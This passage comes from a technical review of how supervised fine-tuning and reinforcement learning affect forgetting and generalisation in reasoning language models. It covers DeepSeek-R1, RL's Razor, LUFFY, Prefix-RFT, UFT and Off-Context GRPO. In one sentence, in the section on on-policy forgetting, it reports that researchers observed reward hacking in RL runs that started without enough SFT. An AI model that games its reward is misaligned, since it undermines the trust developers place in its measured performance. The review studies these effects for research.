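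R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. The model was also weak outside the subjects it was trained on. It scored 46.6 per cent on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions about format, while the finished R1 scored 83.3 per cent.

Accounts differ on why DeepSeek gave R1 a cold start. The revised report calls the motive "primarily product-driven", since users like reasoning written in one language and in the first person. The first version, as quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), cited readability and better performance than R1-Zero. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) adds that the cold start reduces instability early in RL.

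The scores only partly support the claim about performance. R1 scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME, at 79.8 per cent, but lower on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8 against 88.1) and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5 against 75.8). The comparison is not controlled, because R1-Zero's training used about two and a half times as many GPU hours.

### Four stages, two starting points

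R1's pipeline alternates SFT and RL:

1. A cold start on thousands of examples. DeepSeek sampled answers from R1-Zero, kept the correct and readable ones, and used another of its models to rewrite them in a conversational style.
2. RL on mathematics, code, science and logic, with an extra reward for the share of words in the right language.
3. SFT on about 800,000 examples. Some 600,000 were correct reasoning answers from the model that stage 2 produced, and the rest covered writing, translation and other general tasks.
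4. RL on reasoning and general requests together, with learned reward models for helpfulness and safety.

For the large SFT stage, DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base afresh instead of continuing from the RL model, so whatever RL had taught passed into the new model as training text. This avoided one of the harms that advocates of joint training attribute to separate stages, in which SFT overwrites RL's changes to the weights.

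The table gives scores, in per cent, for R1-Zero and for R1 after each stage.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Cold start | Reasoning RL | Large SFT | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 92.8 | 85.7 | 91.9 | 86.4 | 91.8 |

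DeepSeek describes the cold-start model's lower AIME score as a partial degradation compared with R1-Zero. The cold-start model never went through R1-Zero's training, so the lower score is not forgetting. Both models started from V3-Base, and training on a few thousand examples brought the cold-start model most of the way to R1-Zero's score.

Only the two RL stages started from the weights of the previous stage. DeepSeek reports 21 scores for each model, and across these two stages 37 scores rose and 5 fell, with no fall larger than 3.8 points. This is encouraging for RL, but the table omits V3-Base, so it cannot show how much either SFT stage lowered the base model's scores.

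The extra reward for consistent language carried a small alignment tax. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, it kept the model from drifting between languages and left mathematics scores about the same, but slightly lowered coding scores. The learned reward for helpfulness posed a larger problem, because with longer training its score kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

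### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

In the same month, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, 2025) tested how SFT and RL each affect a model's ability to handle a changed task. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B briefly with SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or RL (PPO), using equal computation for both.

One task was a card game in which the model had to combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule. The other task was street navigation, where training used compass directions ("north") and the test used relative ones ("left"). Each task had a text version and a version with images. The table gives accuracy under the changed rules, as the percentage of card hands solved or navigation steps correct.

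| Task | Shared start | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

RL again outperformed SFT when the pictures changed instead of the rules. After training on black suits, accuracy on red suits fell from 23.6 per cent to 13.7 with SFT and rose to 41.2 with RL. On navigation in unfamiliar cities, it fell from 16.7 to 11.1 with SFT and rose to 77.8 with RL, but that benchmark has only 18 routes, so the scores correspond to 3, 2 and 14 routes.

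The fall from 80.8 to 1.3 could come from a narrower failure than the loss of all navigational skill. A model that keeps answering "north" when the rule in the prompt requires "left" gets nearly every step wrong, however well it understands the route. Chu and colleagues show an over-trained model falling back on its training rule in this way. SFT destroyed at least the model's habit of following the rule in the prompt.

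RL's improvement also depended on how many attempts the model had at each problem during training. A program flagged wrong equations, and the model could then try again. RL raised changed-rule accuracy on the text card game by 5.99 points when training allowed up to ten attempts, but by only 0.48 points when it allowed one. The evidence that extended SFT narrows a model is therefore much stronger than the evidence that RL broadens it.

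When Chu and colleagues ran RL on the card game without SFT, every run failed, because the base model wrote long, rambling answers from which their program could not extract an equation to reward. They therefore did not conclude that developers should drop SFT. DeepSeek's much larger base model did not have this problem. RL also failed after too much SFT. It could not rescue a navigation checkpoint whose score on the changed rule had already fallen below 1 per cent.

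They also tried demonstrations that contained mistakes and corrections, and SFT still lost accuracy under the changed rule. They took this as evidence that the loss comes from SFT itself rather than the data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) instead proposes filtering the demonstrations to narrow the gap between SFT and RL.

### An early peak, then a decline

In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues repeated the experiment at checkpoints throughout the SFT run, because a comparison from one checkpoint cannot show when the damage occurred. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test differs from the training data, as the card game with its changed rule does. They used the same Llama model and Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and added a task in which models trained to find the rank of a matrix had to compute a determinant instead.

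The most detailed results are for Llama on the card game. By checkpoint 50 the model had learned the answer format. Accuracy under the changed rule peaked at 17.5 per cent at checkpoint 140 and then declined, while accuracy under the training rule kept rising and the ordinary test loss kept falling. A developer tracking only those last two measures would not have seen the decline.

Jin and colleagues then started RL from many of these checkpoints. It recovered changed-rule accuracy only when it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200, and it rarely exceeded the early peak. They repeated the sweep for Qwen with GRPO:

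| SFT checkpoint | Training rule before RL (%) | Changed rule before RL (%) | Changed rule after RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.1 | 19.7 | 16.7 |
| 400 | 32.5 | 15.4 | 16.7 |
| 800 | 46.6 | 14.1 | 19.7 |
| 1,100 | 57.3 | 13.7 | 16.2 |
| 1,200 | 61.1 | 17.5 | 12.0 |
| 1,600 | 67.5 | 12.8 | 9.8 |

RL raised the score at every checkpoint from 400 to 1,100 and lowered it at all the others. The best score after RL was 19.7 per cent, the same as the best score before RL in this sweep.

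They attribute the window to the advantages, which carry little information when almost all rollouts fail or almost all succeed. For Llama, RL worked when accuracy under the training rule was roughly 40 to 80 per cent. They attribute the recovery itself to the fact that many hands have several solutions. With the cards 1, 3, 6 and a king worth 10, both (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) and (10 × 3 × 1) − 6 make 24. If the demonstration contains only the first solution, SFT treats the second as an error, while an answer checker rewards both.

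The exact position of the peak is quite uncertain. Each score comes from 234 hands, which gives a standard error of about 2.5 points near the peak, and Llama's accuracy ten checkpoints either side of it was 15.8 and 15.0 per cent. Qwen's curve also fits the summary less neatly, since its accuracy on the changed rule had risen back to 17.9 per cent by checkpoint 1,300. The claim that RL cannot beat the best SFT checkpoint is weaker still because the researchers identified that checkpoint by its score on the changed rule, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate how well a method performs.

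They also looked for the cause in the weights. Any weight matrix can be broken down into directions (singular vectors), each with a strength (singular value). Resetting the strengths to their earlier values had almost no effect on accuracy, but resetting the directions changed it substantially. A version of SFT that blocked changes along the strongest directions scored 11.5 per cent on the changed rule at checkpoint 800, compared with 6.0 per cent for ordinary SFT, and did no worse on the training rule. The benefit varied between checkpoints, but it suggests that developers could reduce the damage by modifying SFT itself.

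### Forgetting at equal levels of new skill

The card-game experiment tested transfer to a variant of the trained task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal at MIT measured the loss of unrelated abilities. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and tested it before and after on six general benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and a coding test. In a fourth experiment, they trained a robot-control model to pick up a can and tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

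The researchers did dozens of runs with different learning rates, batch sizes and schedules. They plotted each model's new skill against its old abilities and traced the frontier, the set of models that no other model beat on both counts. Their GRPO runs used a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty, so the objective did not penalize the model for moving away from its starting point.

RL's frontier was almost flat, as the old scores barely moved while accuracy on the new task rose. SFT's frontier sloped down, most steeply in mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp drop in the old scores. Models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all lost a similar amount of old ability when SFT brought them to high accuracy on the chemistry questions.

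### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues next looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. The best one was

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\right)\right],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before fine-tuning, $\pi$ the model after it, and $x$ a prompt from the new task $\tau$. A developer can compute this without any data from the old tasks, which for a general-purpose model would be impossible to list.

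They found the relationship in an image classifier small enough to allow about 500 runs per method. The network first learned to recognise clothes and to sort handwritten digits into odd and even. They then trained it only on the digits and measured how much it forgot about clothes. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different policies could be perfectly accurate. A quadratic function of the KL divergence fitted the forgetting with $R^2 = 0.96$, and SFT and RL runs fell on the same curve. In the language models, $R^2$ was 0.71.

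Changes in the weights predicted forgetting much less well than KL divergence did, with $R^2$ between 0.34 and 0.58. This is evidence against the idea that SFT causes more forgetting just because it changes the weights more. KL divergence in the other direction predicted forgetting almost as well as the favoured direction, with an $R^2$ of 0.93, so this experiment gives developers little reason to prefer measuring one over the other.

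A small example shows how two equally accurate policies can lie at very different distances. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C:

| Policy | A | B | C | Accuracy | KL from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60% | 20% | 20% | 80% | 0 |
| Near policy | 74% | 25% | 1% | 99% | 0.43 |
| Far policy | 1% | 98% | 1% | 99% | 2.74 |

The last column averages over the starting model's probabilities, as in the formula above. For the near policy the sum is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.74) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.25) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.01) = 0.43. Lowering the probability of C adds about 0.60 to each policy's total, as it would for any policy with 99 per cent accuracy. The rest of the far policy's distance comes from lowering the probability of A, which was correct. With KL computed in the other direction, the figures are 0.18 and 1.49, so the near policy is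 still closer.

SFT reaches the far policy if the demonstrations always use B. Nothing in RL pushes the model there, because it samples A three times as often as B, and training rewards both and takes probability mainly from C. The paper proves a version of this for right-or-wrong rewards, showing that policy-gradient training converges to the perfectly accurate policy closest to the start, measured by $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, among those the model can represent. The proof assumes that each update fits its target almost exactly and that the family of representable policies has a convenient geometry, which neural networks generally lack. In practice a gradient step would favour A somewhat more than the theorem implies, because the model samples A more often.

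Two interventions provide stronger evidence than a correlation could. For the digit task, the researchers computed the perfectly accurate policy closest to the original model and drew SFT labels from it. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL did. They also ran SFT on answers from a model already trained with RL, and this matched RL's balance of learning and forgetting. Forgetting in these experiments depended on what behavior the training data moved the model toward, and SFT could cause little forgetting if the demonstrations were close to what the model already did.

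### On-policy data or wrong answers

RL differs from SFT in two ways that could account for the smaller shift. It trains on the model's own rollouts, and it makes wrong answers less likely. The MIT team separated the two on the chemistry questions with four methods:

| Source of answers | Learns from right and wrong answers | Learns from right answers only |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rollouts | GRPO | 1–0 Reinforce |
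| Other models | SimPO | SFT |

1–0 Reinforce gives each correct rollout a weight of 1 and each wrong one a weight of 0, which amounts to SFT on the model's own fresh, correct answers. SimPO trains on pairs and raises the probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one. Models trained with 1–0 Reinforce kept their old abilities about as well as those trained with GRPO, while SimPO caused about as much forgetting as SFT. On-policy data therefore appears to be the factor that reduces forgetting. *RL's Razor* contrasts this with a 2025 study by Lai and colleagues, who also found that RL causes less forgetting than SFT but attributed the difference to RL's use of wrong answers.

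The four-way test covers only one task and one 3-billion-parameter model, and SimPO differs from GRPO in its loss as well as in the source of its training text. The test's result would still be useful to designers of joint methods, because it implies that an ordinary SFT loss need not cause much forgetting when the model trains on text it wrote itself.

Chen and colleagues, whose toy model of overlapping bell curves appeared earlier, reached the same conclusion with four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle, and measured forgetting on other tasks, including two safety tests. GRPO improved the target task with no noticeable drop on the others. SFT on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama sometimes improved the target task more, but it caused more forgetting. A learning rate ten times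 lower reduced the forgetting, but SFT then did not reach the same target accuracy, even with ten passes through the data instead of two.

Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference in most of the experiments, so the penalty was not what protected the old abilities. SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training began still caused significantly more forgetting than RL at a similar gain on the target task. Generating fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced the forgetting substantially, and this takes much less compute than sampling at every step.

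### When on-policy RL forgets

On-policy training does not always preserve old abilities. InstructGPT's RL stage trained on the model's own rollouts with a KL penalty, yet it lowered scores on several benchmarks, and a much stronger penalty did not fully repair the loss in a smaller model. That result is hard to reconcile with a law that predicts forgetting on all other tasks from how far the model moves from its starting point on the new task's prompts.

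Jin and colleagues report an even larger loss with verifiable rewards, after 400 steps of GRPO on Qwen-2.5-7B with no SFT stage. The model's score on a safety benchmark fell from 74.5 to 6.5 and its GPQA score from 33.9 to 15.2, while its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose by only 1.3 points. Random guessing on GPQA's four-option questions would score about 25 per cent, so a score of 15.2 suggests that many answers were no longer in a format that could be scored. Some of the apparent forgetting may therefore be a change of format. The result also comes from a single run, and Jin and colleagues found reward hacking in RL that began without enough SFT.

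These cases suggest that sampling from the current model makes small shifts likely but does not limit them. Each RL update starts from the model's present behaviour, but thousands of updates can add up to a large change. The size of that change depends on the reward. An answer checker accepts any correct solution, including one close to the model's existing habits, whereas a learned reward model that consistently gives a different style higher scores can move the policy steadily away from them. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain why a larger shift damages old skills, and that they did not test the largest models or online training on stored, off-policy rollouts.

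### Losses that RL leaves in place

When the demonstrations come from an outside source, SFT is still probably the main cause of forgetting, and RL then starts from the damaged model. Jin and colleagues measured this in a realistic pipeline. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B with SFT on Open-R1, a public collection of reasoning traces, and then with RL on mathematics using DAPO, a method closely related to GRPO.

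| Benchmark | Before SFT | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions) | 61.4 | 52.1 | 52.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 67.0 | 59.5 | 65.2 |
| Safety | 74.5 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| GPQA | 33.9 | 32.8 | 33.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 67.1 | 65.7 | 71.4 |
| SuperGPQA (knowledge) | 27.7 | 26.4 | 32.1 |
| Average | 55.3 | 51.1 | 54.6 |

RL recovered 85 per cent of the average loss, but the recovery was uneven. The two knowledge tests rose above their original level, which raised the average, while instruction following regained only 0.2 of the 9.2 points it had lost. A 3-billion-parameter model in the same experiment recovered only about a third of its average loss. Both models had their highest average before any SFT, so on these benchmarks RL partly reversed ordinary forgetting rather than restoring a peak reached early in SFT.

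DeepSeek's scores fit this pattern. RL on reasoning alone raised R1's IFEval score from 71.7 to 72.0, while the final RL stage, which included general requests, raised it from 78.1 to 83.3. A mathematics checker doesn't reward following format requests, so RL against it is unlikely to restore that ability. RL also tends to keep a model near its starting point, which protects old abilities when RL comes first but preserves the losses when it follows a damaging SFT stage.

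A developer could reduce this forgetting without joint training by stopping SFT earlier, refreshing the demonstrations with the model's own answers, or going back to the base model and training it on an RL model's rollouts, as DeepSeek did. Joint methods use outside demonstrations throughout RL, so they keep pulling the model toward those demonstrations, which these experiments associate with forgetting. To cause less forgetting than well-run sequential training, they would have to weaken that pull or use demonstrations closer to what the model already writes.

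## Methods that place demonstrations among the model's own answers, 2025

The first joint methods for reasoning models put demonstrations inside the RL stage, mostly so that a demonstration's advantage determines how strongly the model imitates it. Zhao and colleagues distinguish two obstacles that demonstrations can remove. A model may rarely reach a useful partial answer, or it may reach one and then assign too little probability to the correct next token. Showing the model part of a solution removes the first obstacle during training, but at test time the model must write that part itself.

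Demonstrations also create a statistical problem, because the RL update averages over answers sampled from the model, and demonstrations come from another source. The standard correction, importance sampling, multiplies each text's contribution by the model's probability of writing it divided by the source's probability of writing it. The source's probability is often unknown, and the methods below differ mainly in how they handle this.

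### LUFFY

Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced LUFFY in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*. The method adds one complete reasoning trace from DeepSeek-R1 to seven of the model's own rollouts. They mainly trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using about 45,000 mathematics problems whose traces had passed an answer check.

A correct trace gives GRPO a signal even when all seven of the model's own rollouts fail. LUFFY's runs skip the division by the standard deviation, so the trace then has an advantage of 0.875 and each failure −0.125, where the standard formula would give 2.65 and −0.38. The push to imitate the trace weakens as the model learns to solve the problem. The trace's advantage falls to 0.5, the same as that of each correct rollout, when 3 of the 7 rollouts are correct, and to zero when all 7 are.

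For each token of the trace, the importance ratio is

$$\hat r = \frac{\pi_\theta(\text{token})}{\pi_\phi(\text{token})},$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the expert, here DeepSeek-R1. Yan and colleagues set the denominator to 1, because the two models split text into different tokens and computing R1's probabilities would take extra work. That would be exact only if R1 always wrote precisely this trace. The ratio then equals $p$, the probability that the model being trained gives to the expert's token.

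The gradient of a token's probability $p$ is $p$ times the gradient of $\log p$, so a token with a probability of 0.01 gets a hundredth of the weight it would have in SFT. The model often has the most to learn from such tokens, but training reinforced the expert tokens it already favoured, and entropy collapsed much faster than in ordinary RL.

LUFFY's remedy, which Yan and colleagues call policy shaping, replaces the ratio with

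$$f(p) = \frac{p}{p+\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 0.1.$$

The weight on the gradient of $\log p$ becomes $p f'(p) = \gamma p/(p+\gamma)^2$. The table lists each weight multiplied by $1-p$, which gives the upward push on the token's own logit. The advantage is set to 1.

| Token probability | SFT | Ratio without shaping | Ratio with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.009 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.082 |
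| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

Without shaping, the familiar token gets a push nine times as large as the rare one, and shaping reverses this ratio. Shaping helps very rare tokens much less, because it raises a token's weight at most tenfold, and a token with probability 0.0001 still gets only about a thousandth of its SFT weight. The weight $p f'(p)$ never exceeds 0.25, so no single expert token can dominate an update as it can in SFT.

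The method's own ablations show how much depends on this function. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| RL without demonstrations | 45.5 |
| RL without demonstrations, with shaping | 42.0 |
| RL without demonstrations, without clipping | 44.9 |
| One trace in the group | 44.4 |
| One trace, with shaping | 47.8 |
| One trace, with shaping and without clipping | 50.1 |

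Adding demonstrations without shaping was slightly worse than not using them. The last step removes GRPO's limit on how far an update can move the probabilities of the model's own tokens. That limit took effect more often in LUFFY than in ordinary RL, and removing it added 2.3 points. Performance declined when $\gamma$ was above or below 0.1. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), which reproduced LUFFY as a baseline, tried 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2 and also chose 0.1.

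Yan and colleagues prove that training with the importance ratio converges to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, at a rate of $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ steps. The proof requires the ratio to stay between two positive bounds, and its guarantee weakens as the lower bound approaches zero. In the experiments, the ratio is an unclipped token probability, which can be arbitrarily close to zero. The theorem also does not cover the shaping function, so the evidence that LUFFY is stable is experimental.

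Demonstrations helped most clearly where the model's own answers gave RL no reward to learn from. On a harder set of problems, Llama-3.1-8B's reward collapsed to zero under ordinary RL but rose steadily under LUFFY.

LUFFY's models also picked up much of the expert's style. Their answers scored 44.8 for similarity to R1's on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences, compared with 57.5 after SFT and 8.8 after ordinary RL. Yan and colleagues describe this as selective imitation, and the answer lengths give some support. LUFFY's answers averaged 2,832 tokens and the SFT model's 4,646. When the researchers instead added a plain SFT loss to RL, answers grew longer than the demonstrations.

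On three general benchmarks, LUFFY averaged 57.8, about the same as ordinary RL at 57.3. The base model averaged only 15.4, too low a baseline for determining whether training made it forget anything. It scored 18.2 per cent on ARC-c, a mostly four-option test where guessing would give about 25 per cent, so it probably often failed to answer in a usable format.

### Prefix-RFT

Prefix-RFT, introduced in *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), gives the model the opening of a demonstration and lets it write the rest, whereas a complete trace leaves it nothing to work out. The method puts one such hybrid answer in a group with seven ordinary rollouts. The checker scores the final answer, and the prefix and continuation receive the same advantage.

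The prefix covers a random fraction of the demonstration. The upper limit of this fraction stays at 95 per cent, while the lower limit falls from 95 to 5 per cent over 500 steps, following a cosine curve. The average prefix therefore shrinks from 95 per cent of the demonstration to 72.5 per cent halfway through training and 50 per cent at the end. Starting with long prefixes lets the model learn from the ends of demonstrations as well as their beginnings. Drawing the fraction uniformly from the full range throughout training gave lower scores.

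Prefix-RFT does not correct for the source of the prefix. It uses GRPO's standard ratio of a token's probability under the updated model to its probability under the old one. At the first update from a batch, this ratio is 1 for every token, however unlikely the model was to write it. An expert token with a probability of 0.01 therefore gets the same weight as if the model had sampled it, which is 100 times its weight in LUFFY without shaping.

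Rare tokens can then dominate the update. When Huang and colleagues trained on every prefix token, the gradient was more than twice as large as in ordinary RL, and the answers became much longer. They therefore train on only the 20 per cent of prefix tokens where the model's next-token distribution has the highest entropy. The model's first choice matched the demonstration at 30 per cent of these positions, compared with 99.9 per cent for the lowest-entropy fifth.

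| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 45.5 |
| Prefix supplied, but no training on its tokens | 45.4 |
| Training on all prefix tokens | 45.7 |
| Training on the 20% with highest entropy | 51.8 |
| All eight answers start from one prefix, no training on it | 33.8 |

Giving the model a good start to an answer without training on that start did not help, as would be expected if learning to continue a partial answer is different from learning to reach it. The last version scored very low for a similar reason. The model never practised starting an answer itself, whereas Prefix-RFT keeps seven complete rollouts in every group.

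Huang and colleagues' explanation of why the filter works is less complete. They present the filter as a way to stop demonstrations from dominating, yet the selected fifth of the tokens carries 78 per cent of the prefix's gradient. Removing the other 22 per cent of the gradient raised the average by six points, so the choice of tokens probably matters more than the total size of the update. Selecting 20 per cent of the tokens at random did worse, which supports this. The filter leaves out positions where the model assigns high probability to a token other than the expert's, and where imitation would abruptly change the model's existing behaviour.

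Prefix-RFT can also penalize a correct prefix, because the model's continuation can fail. If it does and 2 of the 7 other rollouts succeed, the hybrid answer has an advantage of −0.25, and training makes the selected expert tokens less likely. LUFFY avoids this because its filtered traces are always correct. In practice, answers with a prefix received higher rewards than the group average throughout training, so on balance the model learned to imitate the prefixes.

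Huang and colleagues also tested whether the method adds new ability, by giving each model 2,048 attempts at every AIME problem. Prefix-RFT solved 29 of the 30 problems from 2024 at least once, compared with 26 for the base model and 27 for both RL and LUFFY. It solved 23 of the 2025 problems, and the other three models solved 21 each. Demonstrations are supposed to expand the range of problems a model can solve, but the gain here was only two or three problems on each year's exam.

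In another test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 39.8 with demonstrations from a weak model of the same size, almost as high as the 41.1 it averaged with demonstrations from DeepSeek-R1. With ordinary RL it scored 30.0. Much of the benefit may therefore come from a way of reasoning that both sets of demonstrations share, and less from solutions only a strong model could find.

The papers on LUFFY and Prefix-RFT both report higher average scores for their methods than for SFT followed by RL. However, both use the same figure for that baseline, 48.2, and other researchers later found that software bugs had affected it.

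### UFT and the value of a hint

Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2025), in *UFT*, give every rollout a hint, which is the first few steps of a written solution, and phase the hints out during training. The hint contains at most five steps. The average number starts near 4.75, falls along a cosine curve to about 0.25 by step 300, and is zero for the last 200 steps. For a hint of $l$ steps, the objective is

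$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[R_l - \beta D_l + \beta\sum_{i=1}^{l}\log\pi_\theta(z_i\mid x, z_1,\dots,z_{i-1})\right].$$

Here $R_l$ is the RL objective for the part the model writes, $D_l$ is the KL penalty on that part, and $z_i$ is the $i$-th step of the written solution to problem $x$. The last term is the SFT objective for the hint, weighted by $\beta = 0.001$.

UFT does not treat the hint as text the model sampled, so it needs no importance ratio. Its bias comes from the prompts, because for 300 steps the model mostly practises finishing solutions that someone else began. An earlier method, R³, samples hint lengths uniformly from the full range throughout training. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar warn that relying on hints for that long often makes performance collapse at test time, when there are no hints. Cutting the hint in fixed stages made training unstable, because most solutions have ten sentences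 or fewer and losing even one changes the task abruptly.

UFT helped small models most. Across nine tests, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 9.45 per cent with UFT and 3.25 with RL. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored slightly lower with UFT than with RL, at 30.93 and 32.15. Hints alone were not always enough. With the same schedule but no SFT term, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model did worse than after SFT alone. Even so, a small fixed weight may teach little. When Huang and colleagues gave prefix tokens a constant weight of 0.001, following UFT, their model did no better than with ordinary RL. (They report an average of 43.8, but the six scores they list average 45.5.)

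The theoretical argument for UFT treats problem-solving as a search tree. At each of $H$ steps the model chooses among $B$ options, which gives $B^H$ possible answers. For any RL algorithm without hints, there is a problem on which it must try at least

$$\frac{B^H}{4K}$$

answers before it succeeds half the time, where $K$ is the number of correct answers. The proof hides the correct answers at random among all the possible ones, so failed attempts give no clue to where they are. With hints, a version of UFT needs only on the order of

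$$\frac{B\,H^5(\log B)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

attempts, where $\Delta$ is the gap in reward between a correct answer and the best wrong one.

This is because hints let the model learn the solution from the end backwards. When a hint stops one step before the answer, the model has only $B$ options to try. Once it can finish from there, a hint that stops two steps before the answer becomes manageable too, and so on back to the start.

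With 10 options, 20 steps and the paper's reward gap of 0.9, the lower bound without hints is 2.5 × 10¹⁹ attempts. With hints, the method's guarantee, including constants, is about 7 × 10¹² attempts if the model starts with equal probabilities for all options. The guarantee is lower than the bound without hints only for 13 or more steps.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The model has a separate adjustable number for every option at every point in the tree, so learning in one place changes nothing elsewhere.
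- $\beta$ is small, and its permitted maximum shrinks roughly with the square of the number of steps.
- Hint lengths stay evenly distributed throughout training, unlike in the experiments.
- At every point along a sampled answer, the algorithm tries all $B$ options, and at the end it keeps the best of its intermediate models.

These conditions also limit what the result implies about joint training. The bound holds for arbitrarily small $\beta$, and $\beta$ multiplies the SFT term, so the speed-up comes from the hints and needs almost no imitation. The theorem also compares a learner that has a correct solution to the problem with one that does not. In this simplified setting, SFT on that solution would reach 50 per cent success without trying any answers. The theorem therefore shows the value of having demonstrations, but not whether a joint method uses them better than SFT followed by RL.

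### Correcting for the hint

LUFFY cannot compute a proper importance ratio because it lacks the expert's probabilities. Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, avoid this problem by having the model write every word itself. They add part of a reference solution to the prompt and ask for a full solution in the model's own words. Training then makes successful answers more likely from the original prompt, without the guidance. For each token the ratio is

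$$\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(\text{token}\mid x,\ \text{earlier tokens})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{token}\mid g(x),\ \text{earlier tokens})},$$

where $x$ is the original prompt, $g(x)$ the guided one and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the model that wrote the answer. Both probabilities are available. If the guidance made a token ten times more likely, the token counts a tenth as much.

They use a small example to show what can go wrong without a correction. A model chooses between a shortcut, such as copying the hint, and a robust method. The shortcut always works with guidance and never without it, while the robust method works with some fixed probability either way. Training on guided success alone makes the model choose the shortcut every time, so it fails every unguided problem. In their experiments, treating guided answers as if they had come from the original prompt inflated the gradients until the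 reward collapsed.

If the model solves a problem with probability $a$ on its own and $b$ with guidance, the correction for whole answers multiplies successes by an average of $a/b$ and failures by an average of $(1-a)/(1-b)$. When $a$ is 1 per cent and $b$ is 50 per cent, these factors are 0.02 and 1.98. Agrawal and colleagues interpret this as giving credit only for what the model could have done without help.

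The same property limits how much the model can learn from guidance. The corrected update for whole answers is provably unbiased: on average, it equals the gradient of unguided success, which is proportional to $a$. Guidance can make that estimate less noisy by replacing rare, heavily weighted successes with frequent, lightly weighted ones, but it does not make the average update larger. If the model never solves the problem alone, the average is zero whatever the guidance contains. As $a$ approaches zero, the pushes away from different failed answers also cancel out on average, which weakens Agrawal and colleagues' argument that failures can still provide a signal on hard problems.

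In the experiments, the correction applies to each token separately, which is much milder than correcting for the whole answer. Suppose each token of a 500-token answer is 1 per cent less likely without guidance. The ratio for the whole answer is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, but the ratio for each token is 0.99. Successful answers therefore keep most of their credit, but the proof of unbiasedness no longer applies. This departure from the theory may partly explain why the method can learn from problems that the model almost never solves.

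A longer hint also makes the correction noisier. If each of the $n$ tokens in the hint changes the log-probability of an answer token by at most $\eta$, the variance of that token's correction is at most $e^{2n\eta}-1$. With $\eta$ at 0.01, this limit is 6.4 for a 100-token hint and about 400 for a 300-token hint. Agrawal and colleagues therefore choose from five solution prefixes, using the shortest one that leads the model to at least one correct answer in eight attempts.

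Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on 595 problems that it had failed 64 times in a row. The average score on three mathematics benchmarks was 31.7 per cent with the correction, 30.3 with the best uncorrected method and 27.8 with ordinary GRPO. Most of the modest lead over the best uncorrected method comes from one benchmark, Gaokao2023, where scores varied by about two points between training runs.

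For the 3-billion-parameter model, the corrected method again had the highest benchmark average, 25.2 per cent, compared with 24.0 for the best uncorrected method. However, the model solved only 1.3 per cent of the hard training problems after corrected training, compared with 6.1 per cent after uncorrected training and 1.0 per cent after ordinary GRPO. These figures come from one run of each method, but they are consistent with the arithmetic of the correction, which keeps the model from relying on hints and in doing so removes much of what the hints could teach it about the hardest problems.

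## Methods that weigh or alternate the two losses, 2025 and 2026

LUFFY and Prefix-RFT pass demonstrations through the RL loss. A second family of methods keeps the ordinary SFT loss and combines it with the RL loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = a\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + b\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}.$$

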